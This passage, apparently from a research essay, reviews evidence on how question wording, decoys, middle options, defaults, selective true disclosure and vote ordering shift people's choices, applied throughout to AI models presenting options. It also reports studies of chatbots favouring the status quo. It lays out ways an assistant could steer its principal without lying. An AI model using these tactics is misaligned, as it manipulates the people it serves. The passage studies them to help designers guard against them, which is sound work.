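The two accounts call for different remedies. Fewer and easier questions should reduce satisficing, but they do much less for a person who answers sincerely from a small sample of their own thoughts. That person would need help bringing more of those thoughts to mind.

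### Rules for neutral questions, and what testing can show

Survey designers have drawn working rules from these experiments and from practice:

- Use simple, familiar words, and ask about one thing at a time.
- Avoid loaded terms, double negatives and wording that assumes an answer.
- Name both sides, and ask people to choose between them instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one.
- Let people say that they have no opinion.
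- Build the list of options from what people say when they answer freely.
- Vary the order of the options, and usually put general questions before specific ones.

The rule to keep questions short is less reliable. When Charles Cannell and his colleagues lengthened a question about health problems without adding content, people reported more of their health problems. The longer question gave them more time to think and may also have seemed more important.

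Following the rules for wording questions doesn't guarantee neutrality. Adding "or oppose" to "Do you favour this?" generally changes the answers little. Spelling out the alternative often changes them a lot, but it can also introduce new issues, so that people are no longer answering the same question. The designer still has to choose which alternative to name.

Researchers pretest survey questions by asking a small group what they think each one means. This would soon reveal a word that nobody understands, such as "proportion", but it is much worse at finding a wording that everyone understands and that pushes their answers in one direction. Schuman and his colleagues found that the order of two questions about abortion changed people's answers. They asked respondents to explain their answers to find out why, but the explanations were the same in both orders.

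A split-ballot experiment can detect a wording or order effect, but as Kalton and Schuman point out, it measures only whether two versions give consistent results. A researcher can in principle check the answers to a factual question against records. There is no such record for an opinion, so when two wordings produce different results, the experiment usually cannot identify the better one. Even when the results match, both wordings may have the same slant.

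Experienced analysts therefore put little trust in a single percentage. They prefer to compare groups who answered the same question, hoping that any bias affects both groups equally and cancels out. Sometimes it doesn't. Men valued pay and advancement more than women did when Schuman and Presser showed respondents the card, but not when respondents answered freely. An assistant can rarely use such a comparison, because it needs to know whether this user wants the new supplier, not whether they want it more than someone else does.

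### The ratings that train AI

Developers already train language models on people's answers to questions like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that would earn higher ratings. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined whether these ratings reflect stable preferences.

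Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in one existing dataset in which an annotator scored the same exchange differently on separate occasions, by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a model's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the cases. Since they selected only inconsistent ratings, these cases do not show how common such answers are overall.

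One study examined wording using a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The researchers picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms.

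Not all of this is a framing effect. The average rating for the reactor requests fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. For a pair of requests about security research, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences cancelled out, which looks more like inconsistent rating than a consistent effect of either wording. No annotator rated an identical request twice, so the data cannot separate inconsistent rating from an effect of wording.

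Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two pairs of requests, and reported that approximately 13% of them gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content. That is two people, and with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the survey's other results, which imply that the average rating for one pair moved by about 26 points. If 13 of the 15 people had changed their ratings by less than 15 points, the other two would have had to change theirs by almost the entire scale. The survey supports the view that wording can affect these ratings, but it doesn't provide a useful estimate of how often.

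The larger dataset gives more reason for concern. More consistent annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better model.

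Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the question on purpose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for coins and for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. A learning algorithm has to assume something about how people choose. One type assumes that they prefer the path that has scored more points so far, and another that they prefer the path closer to the best possible play. A path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination could win under the first assumption and lose under the second.

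Three groups of nine people each answered a different question:

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | To influence people as little as possible |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | To make answers depend on points so far |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | To make answers depend on quality of play |

Both new questions moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but only the shift towards points so far was statistically significant. The algorithms still learned to play well more often from the answers to the new questions. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as its points. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards judging the quality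 of play.

These wordings change the question itself as well as its frame, since someone can prefer one path and truthfully say that the other has better immediate outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value, and in the game they could check the results against the scoring rules they had taught. A developer who asks people about their own lives has no such rules. If a new wording makes the answers fit the algorithm better, people may be expressing themselves more clearly, or they may only be answering a different question whose answers are easier for the algorithm to use.

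## How decoys, middle options and defaults change the choice

Survey researchers mostly vary the wording of a question. An assistant can also keep the wording the same but add an option that hardly anyone will pick, or decide which option takes effect if the user does not reply. Either change can affect which of the other options people choose.

### Regularity and the decoy

Suppose 40 of 100 people choose coffee when a café offers coffee or tea. If the café adds hot chocolate, some coffee drinkers may switch to it, but there seems to be no reason for a tea drinker to switch to coffee. Choice theorists call this condition regularity: adding an option to a menu should never raise the share of people who choose an option that was already there. In symbols, if menu A is part of a larger menu B, and x is on both,

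Pr(x; A) ≥ Pr(x; B).

Regularity holds whenever each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked option available. Anyone who picks x from the larger menu ranks it above everything else there, including everything else on the smaller menu, so they would pick x from the smaller menu too.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed how to break the condition with a third option that almost nobody wants. One of their examples used beer:

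| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The target dominates the decoy because it costs the same and tastes better, but the competitor costs more than the decoy and so does not dominate it. The decoy gives no one a reason to prefer the target to the competitor, so the target's share should stay the same or fall.

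Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices like this one among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy, but adding it raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The increase was 13 points when the decoy was even weaker than the target on the target's weak attribute, like the beer above, but only 4 when it matched the target's quality and fell between the two beers on price. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was about three points, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

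A decoy may work by giving people a reason for their choice. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who cannot decide between two options pick the one that is easier to justify, and an option is easier to justify when it is clearly better than a decoy. In his experiment with 372 students, 31% chose a $1.90 beer over a better one at $2.80. The share rose to 43% when he added a decoy that the cheaper beer dominated, and fell to 19% when he added one that the more expensive beer dominated. Decoys had more effect on students who expected to defend their choices in class. An employee who uses an assistant to choose software for a whole department would probably also have to defend the choice.

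People can break regularity for good reasons. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes willing to order the steak once the restaurant adds a pricier lobster. A menu can also give people information about what is normal or good value. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky tried to rule out the effect of such information by showing people five microwave ovens before asking them to choose among some of them. When the options were a Panasonic at 35% off and a smaller Emerson with the same discount, 43% chose the Panasonic. When the menu also included a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, 60% chose the first Panasonic, although everyone had already seen all three.

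### Why the middle option gains

An option can also become more popular when a new option is added that is not inferior to any of the existing ones. Simonson and Tversky asked 106 people to choose between Minolta cameras at about $170 and $240, and they split evenly. When another 115 people were also offered a model at about $470, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

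People who want the $470 camera would presumably have taken the $240 one if it were the best available, so adding the $470 camera should have drawn its 21% share from the $240 camera, leaving shares of 50%, 29% and 21%. Instead, the cheapest camera's share fell 28 points, from 50% to 22%. Simonson called this the compromise effect. In his own experiment, an option's share was about 17.5 points higher on average when it was in the middle of the menu.

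Simonson and Tversky explain the effect by extending loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They suggest that people compare the options with each other and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. The cheapest and most expensive cameras each have one large disadvantage compared with the other, while the middle camera has only small ones. The compromise effect can occur without breaking regularity, because the middle option may lose some buyers to the new one as long as the other original option loses proportionally more.

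When options differ in price and quality, adding a middle option often draws more people from the cheaper one than from the more expensive one. Simonson and Tversky found that 51% of people chose a $40 cassette player and 49% chose a $150 one when those were the only options. When they added a $65 player, the $40 player's share fell to 9%, while the $150 player's fell only to 43%. An assistant that habitually offers basic, standard and premium versions may therefore move people away from the basic one, even though every version is a sensible purchase.

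A third option can change the choice even when it is unavailable. Simonson asked students to choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. The 12-hour battery got 66% of choices when the students also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40% when they saw an unavailable 16-hour one. An assistant that mentions a sold-out hotel, perhaps to be thorough, can change which of the remaining hotels looks moderate.

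### Tables, pictures and prose

Decoys are much less dependable than the early experiments suggested. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies in which the effect depended heavily on how people learned about the options. When numbers alone described every attribute, the decoy worked in four of five cases. When a picture or a verbal description accompanied the numbers, it worked in two of five. The decoy never produced a significant gain for the target in the 27 studies where people could perceive at least one attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph.

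In two of their comparisons, the options stayed the same and only the presentation changed:

| Choice and presentation | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, odds as a number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, odds as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

The drop in the last row was not quite statistically significant, and it did not recur in a much larger repeat of the study. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce two results in Simonson and Tversky's paper.

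Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce a decoy effect, and only 11 attempts produced a reliable one. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found the effect no more often than expected by chance. Frederick and colleagues found something similar when they repeated an older experiment that described quality in both numbers and words. The decoy worked with the original materials, but not after they removed the numbers and kept the words.

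More recently, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people with tables of numbers and with bar graphs, and found a robust decoy effect overall. Its size depended on whether people saw numbers or graphs and on the order of the options, but not on whether the table listed the options in rows or columns. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they do not, such as its colour. This distinction may explain why decoys can work with bars but not with photographs, since the length of a bar is an amount.

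An assistant that describes suppliers in prose, as "reliable but a little slow" or "cheap, with mixed reviews", is therefore unlikely to create a strong decoy by accident. Putting the same suppliers in a table, with a price and a score out of ten for each, comes much closer to the conditions in which decoys work. But prose makes options harder to compare and gives the assistant more adjectives to choose, so it isn't safer overall. A better precaution is to keep the table and remove any option that another one dominates. Software can check for this easily, but only on the attributes in the table, so it might remove a laptop that loses on price, weight and battery life but is the only one a local shop can repair.

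Removing dominated options doesn't prevent the compromise effect, because none of the options in the camera example was dominated. Those participants also saw catalogue pictures and descriptions, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on showing options as a bare table of numbers. When three options trade price against quality, one of them is in the middle, and whoever sets the menu's range of price and quality decides which one.

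### Three reasons why defaults work

An assistant might write, "I'll renew the current contract on Friday unless you tell me otherwise." Renewal is then the default. Apart from fixing what each side falls back on in a negotiation, a default often attracts people who could reject it at almost no cost. Researchers usually give three explanations:

- Effort: accepting the default saves the person from filling in a form or thinking the matter through.
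- Implied advice: people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Reference point: people treat the default as what they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Effort probably explains much of the effect of defaults on retirement saving. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 49% among those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund.

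Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found evidence in 2006 that people read a default as implied advice. People who learned that a government had made organ donation the default were more likely to conclude that its policymakers thought people ought to be donors. This inference may be sensible, like inferences from a speaker's choice of words, but it will mislead people if an assistant preselects an option only out of habit.

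*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), an Irish experiment, came close to isolating the effect of the reference point. A nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Some people read that the layout was planned, and others that it was already in place. People rated the same layout lower when it was described as planned, and this difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver. Neither answer took more effort, since people only had to give a rating. They may still have assumed that a layout already in use had proved workable.

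The explanations call for different precautions. An assistant can reduce the role of effort by making every option equally easy to select. It can address implied advice by saying whether it means the default as a recommendation. Neither step does much to reduce the effect of a reference point, because the user will still compare each alternative with the arrangement they have.

### Organ donation

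The best-known evidence on defaults comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). In countries that counted people as organ donors unless they objected, nearly everyone was a potential donor, including 99.98% of Austrians. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% were. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online whether they would be donors after moving to a new state. The share who chose or stayed with donation was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the gap between opting in and opting out.

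The number of registered donors in a country is a poor guide to how many transplants it carries out. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donation by about 16%, far less than the difference in registration, partly because doctors commonly ask the family and hospitals need staff to arrange donations. Even that gain is now in doubt. In 2019 Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation after death between presumed consent and opt-in systems. Such comparisons are difficult because countries differ in much besides their defaults, so in 2024 Mattea Dallacker and colleagues looked at five countries that had switched to presumed consent. They found that the switch did not increase donation.

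When someone else still has to make a further decision, a default can change what people have officially agreed to without changing what happens. But when an assistant renews a contract because its user did not reply, no one else has to decide, so the default can take effect in full.

### How large these effects are on average

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz, Eric Johnson and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults. The average effect was d = 0.68, roughly equivalent to 65% of people choosing an option when it is the default and 35% when it is not. The effects varied widely. They were larger where people were likely to see the default as advice or as what they already had, and smaller in choices about the environment.

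Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. A nudge, such as a default, changes the setting of a choice in a way that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or much changing incentives. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results on many kinds of nudges, covering over two million people, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. They saw signs of publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and estimated that correcting for a moderate amount of it would lower the average to about 0.31.

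Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later that year with a method that averages over many possible forms of publication bias. Their corrected estimate was d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, and they concluded that no evidence for nudging remained. Such corrections rely on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, so 0.04 is also uncertain. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided publication bias by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units, whose 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in those trials raised the targeted behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

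Defaults may still have a sizeable effect, since the averages also cover reminders, labels and redesigned letters, and few of the nudge units' trials changed a default. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed greatly, so some nudges could work well even if the average is close to zero. But selective publication may have inflated the figure of 0.68 for defaults too. A designer who wants to know how far an assistant's defaults steer its users would do better to vary those defaults and measure the result than to rely on any of these averages.

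### Chatbots that favour what already exists

Language models that draft menus can also be biased toward some options, and one such bias resembles the Irish result. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about car purchases, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When the researchers asked whether to go ahead with a policy, the answer was yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) reports that the policies involved the same trade-offs in both versions. This test covered six chatbots, and the advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

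*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that, across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the current course than changing it. This figure appears to come from the same research. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study in which models were more inclined than humans to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas. The models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the researchers phrased the question. That tendency alone cannot explain the Waterloo result, because it would lower agreement with both existing and new plans.

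Some caution about change is reasonable, because replacing a policy costs money and one that has run for years has at least proved workable. Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo, accepts that favouring the status quo may be good in areas such as proven medical advice. But a model that applies the same caution everywhere will also favour the status quo when it writes a list of options for its principal.

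Suppose a manager asks an assistant for options, and that the current supplier and a new one are equally good. The assistant lists an option only if it would endorse it, and it does so at the rates in the Waterloo study. If it judges each supplier separately, its menus will look like this:

| Suppliers on the menu | Share of menus |
|---|---|
| Current supplier only | 46% |
| Both | 24% |
| New supplier only | 10% |
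| Neither | 20% |

The assistant lists only the current supplier more than four times as often as it lists only the new one. It has no stake in the contract and has said nothing false. Even when it lists both suppliers, it may make renewal the default because renewal seems safer. If it adds a third option that changes even more, such as moving the work in-house, the new supplier becomes the middle option and may be chosen more often. If it instead adds a slightly worse contract with the current supplier to a table of prices and scores, it creates a decoy for renewal.

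Wynes suggests that people who want advice ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. A manager who sees only the current supplier on the list may not think to ask, so a designer could have the assistant make that case before it writes the list.

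## How true but selective information changes the choice

An assistant can offer a fair set of options with no default and still affect the answer through the consequences it mentions. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to change suppliers. The assistant truthfully reports that the new supplier is 8% cheaper and delivers a day sooner, but leaves out that its workers went on strike twice last year. Philosophers have several tests for when an omission like this is misleading. Economists have asked a narrower question, which is how much someone who never lies can influence a listener who reasons perfectly.

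### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers.) She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone.

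The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full outcome. If he chose an investigation that always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

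| Defendant | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |
| All (100) | 60 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the judge infers that half of such defendants are guilty, so she convicts. When it points to innocence, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. Overall, she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. She reasons correctly, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

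The only limit that correct reasoning places on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). An acquittal is equally bad for the prosecutor whether the judge is slightly doubtful or completely sure, so he does best when the evidence either convinces her that the defendant is innocent or makes her just confident enough of guilt to convict. If the share of guilty defendants is p and the judge convicts at a higher threshold t, he can win convictions in at most p/t of cases. With a threshold of 90%, he could win only a third.

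The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70.

### What the prosecutor's result depends on

The central assumption is that the prosecutor commits to his investigation before he knows its outcome, cannot hide or alter the outcome, and tells the judge which investigation he chose. This commitment helps him because, if he could secretly make every result point to guilt, a judge who expected this would learn nothing from his reports and would acquit everyone.

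Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that laws and institutions often supply this commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with less power to commit can never gain more than one with full commitment, so no prosecutor could do better than 60% with this judge.

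That ceiling applies only if the judge knows how the prosecutor produces his evidence. If she wrongly believed that his investigations were always accurate, he could choose one that pointed to guilt every time, and she would convict everyone. Users of AI assistants may be in a similar position. Training gives an assistant fairly stable habits about what to look up and mention. These habits work somewhat like a commitment, but few users know what they are.

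The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes at the start. If only 25% of defendants were guilty and he used the same investigation, the evidence would implicate 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. The judge would put the chance of guilt at 44% and acquit them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) extends the example to an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the share of guilty defendants. He might implicate fewer innocent people to be safe. An assistant that has worked with someone for a year probably has a good idea of what they already believe, so it would need a smaller safety margin.

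### Why silence can give a seller away

The prosecutor's power comes from choosing what to find out. A seller usually knows the facts already and chooses only which ones to reveal. Under some conditions, that choice gives the seller no power.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but may not lie. Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers take silence to mean an average box of 50. A seller with more than 50 apples will then label the box with the number to get a better price. Buyers realise that only boxes with 50 or fewer remain unlabelled, and lower their estimate to 25. Sellers with more than 25 apples then label theirs too. This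 process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Similarly, if an assistant tells a manager everything about a supplier except its strike record, and the manager knows the assistant has seen that record, the manager should assume it is bad.

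Disclosure usually has a cost, even if it is only the reader's time. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost rules out unravelling only if it is so high that some sellers would rather let buyers believe the worst than pay it.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling can also stop when the buyer has only a few possible responses. Suppose the price of a box is fixed, and a buyer will take it only if she expects at least 60 apples. Every seller with 20 or more apples says "at least 20". The average of the numbers from 20 to 100 is 60, so she buys. A seller with 90 apples has no reason to say more, because she is already buying. About 80% of boxes sell this way, compared with about 41% if every seller stated the number. This happens even though the buyer knows what the sellers are doing and they haven't committed to doing it. Many of an assistant's questions,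 such as whether to go ahead with a plan, also allow only a few responses, yes or no.

Businesses don't always act as if customers assume the worst about a company that withholds information. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If customers had already assumed the worst about restaurants that disclosed nothing, most restaurants would have had little to lose.

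### Consequences the principal has never thought of

A listener can be sceptical of a speaker's silence only if they know what the speaker could have mentioned. Li and Schipper (2024), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, model mathematically what happens when the listener does not know this. They treat an object's value as a sum with one uncertain term for each characteristic, and a bidder who is unaware of a characteristic leaves its term out.

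Being unaware of a factor is different from being uncertain about it. Suppose a supplier's value depends on its price, its speed and the legal risk created by where it stores customer data. A manager who is uncertain about storage assumes an average risk when estimating the supplier's value, and can lower that estimate if the assistant avoids the subject. A manager who has never thought about storage leaves the risk out of the estimate and won't notice that the assistant avoided it.

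*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) applies this to a buyer who does not know that a quality rating exists. If the seller does not mention the rating, the buyer's beliefs do not change, so any seller with a below-average rating prefers to say nothing and the unravelling never starts. Schipper and other co-authors likewise found that sellers disclose everything when buyers are fully aware, but may not when buyers are unaware. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the principal designs a contract without knowing about every type of agent she might face, and an agent tells her about the missing type only when the agent benefits from doing so.

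Economists have tested the prediction in a laboratory, using goods with two features. Sellers' information came out when buyers knew of both features, but not when buyers did not know the second existed. This matches the theory, but a closer look at the results gave a different reason, which was that some sellers naively mentioned the second feature and buyers became confused.

A general suspicion that something is missing doesn't help much. The manager can be sure that there are consequences nobody has mentioned, but some may favour the new supplier and others the old one, so the suspicion gives no reason to shift towards either.

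Informed people can sometimes protect uninformed ones. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm deciding whether to advertise that its product contains a potentially harmful ingredient. The firm is more likely to advertise this when more consumers already know about the ingredient, and the advertising can then reach consumers who don't. An assistant that speaks to each user separately could discuss the ingredient only with those who ask about it, which would remove this protection.

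### What people do with an incomplete list

These models assume that people reason perfectly about everything they are aware of. Real people also give too little weight to things they know about but do not see on the list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment.

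College students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version listed six kinds of problem (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism), followed by "all other problems". Two shorter versions each named only three of the six. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused. If they had allowed for the missing categories, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems".

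| Who saw which diagram | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing had been lost |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, without battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Participants assigned most of the missing failures to the categories still on the page. In the first short version, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. This happened even though the instructions warned that the diagram probably did not cover every possibility, and the mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged cars less likely to fail to start.

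The students may not have thought of the missing problems, or they may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested both explanations and a third, that people were unsure which problems belonged in which category. People consult an assistant partly because they believe it knows what matters, so trust could make the effect stronger in its case.

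People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems when the diagram showed them as two categories instead of one. An assistant could therefore make a drawback seem larger by splitting it into two bullet points. The amount of detail in each category made little difference, so even a brief mention of a drawback may have most of the effect of a full explanation.

People tend to give vivid consequences more weight than dull ones. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes, the typical estimate was 564 for tornadoes and 1,476 for diabetes. The true figures were about 99 and almost 39,000. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) traced such errors partly to how easily people could remember or imagine each kind of death. People could not correct for this even when the researchers told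 them to, so a warning at the top of an assistant's answer may not help much either.

The first number people saw also anchored their estimates. One group was told that 50,000 Americans died each year in motor accidents, and another that 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but the two groups' estimates of deaths from other causes differed by up to a factor of five.

### Why an AI has to select

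A capable AI may have to choose which facts to mention, because it may foresee thousands of consequences. If changing suppliers has 3,000 consequences and the manager spends ten seconds on each, reading the list will take more than eight hours. Some facts also take much longer than ten seconds to understand. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain his ulcer research fully might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient would have no good way to check.

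Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only k of N facts, there is an equilibrium in which a self-interested seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose one supplier scores 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7 on five measures, and another scores 9, 9, 8, 2 and 1. If the manager has time for only three scores, both reports will show 9, 9 and 8. A sceptical manager will not overrate the suppliers on average, but cannot tell which is better.

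An AI with no interest in the outcome would not choose the most favourable facts, but it would still need a way to decide which facts to mention. It could mention the consequences with the largest effects, but to compare a saving with a lost job or a small risk of a data leak, it would have to know how much the manager cares about each. It could mention whatever is most likely to change the manager's decision, but that also depends on what the manager wants, which is often what the AI is asking to find out. A random sample would contain mostly trivia, and its contents would depend on whether the AI had counted the risk of strikes as one consequence or five.

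Even a single risk can require a choice between true figures. Slovic and colleagues note that about one in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth fastening. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of dying was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts. Adding more figures doesn't always solve this problem. Readers of a contraceptive's leaflet for patients thought that the drug multiplied the risk of death from blood clots by 5.1, while readers of the leaflet for doctors put it at 2.5. Yet those who read the patients' leaflet estimated a much lower overall death rate, 1 in 40,000 compared with 1 in 2,000.

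The AI could ask the manager to set the standard, as Armstrong advised the valet to do with the photo albums. The manager could then name price, speed and anything else they thought of, but would leave out data storage if it had never occurred to them. The AI could also explain which standard it had used, so the manager could allow for it. That would prevent only some mistakes. The judge knew exactly how the prosecutor had chosen his evidence, and she still convicted 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants.

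## How control of the agenda can settle the outcome

An assistant can describe every option fully and fairly and still influence the result by choosing which options its principal compares first. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting power for the influence that comes from controlling which options come up for decision and in what order. They have mostly studied it in committees and legislatures, but much of what they found also applies to one person answering an assistant's questions.

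### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose the heads of three departments have to choose a supplier, and an assistant collects their votes. They rank the suppliers as follows:

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Operations | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
| Sales | Cedar | Ash | Birch |

Two of the three prefer Ash to Birch, two prefer Birch to Cedar, and two prefer Cedar to Ash, which makes a majority cycle. If the assistant asks about Ash and Birch first, Ash wins but then loses to Cedar. If it starts with Birch and Cedar, Birch wins but then loses to Ash. Whichever supplier the assistant holds back until the second vote wins, so it can produce any of the three results without changing how it describes the suppliers.

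The US Congress and the British Parliament vote this way, putting two options against each other and then the winner against the next. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) showed in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that a computer can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, if one exists. In the real voting data they examined, such an order usually did not exist. One option often beats every other in a direct vote, and that option wins in any order under this procedure.

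### Circles in one person's choices

A single person's choices can also form a circle. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) pointed to circular preferences that researchers had observed in individuals, and offered a theory that predicts them when people judge by several criteria. Suppose the three rows of the table are one manager's rankings of the suppliers on price, speed and reliability. If she always picks the supplier that is better on two of the three criteria, she will prefer Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Ash.

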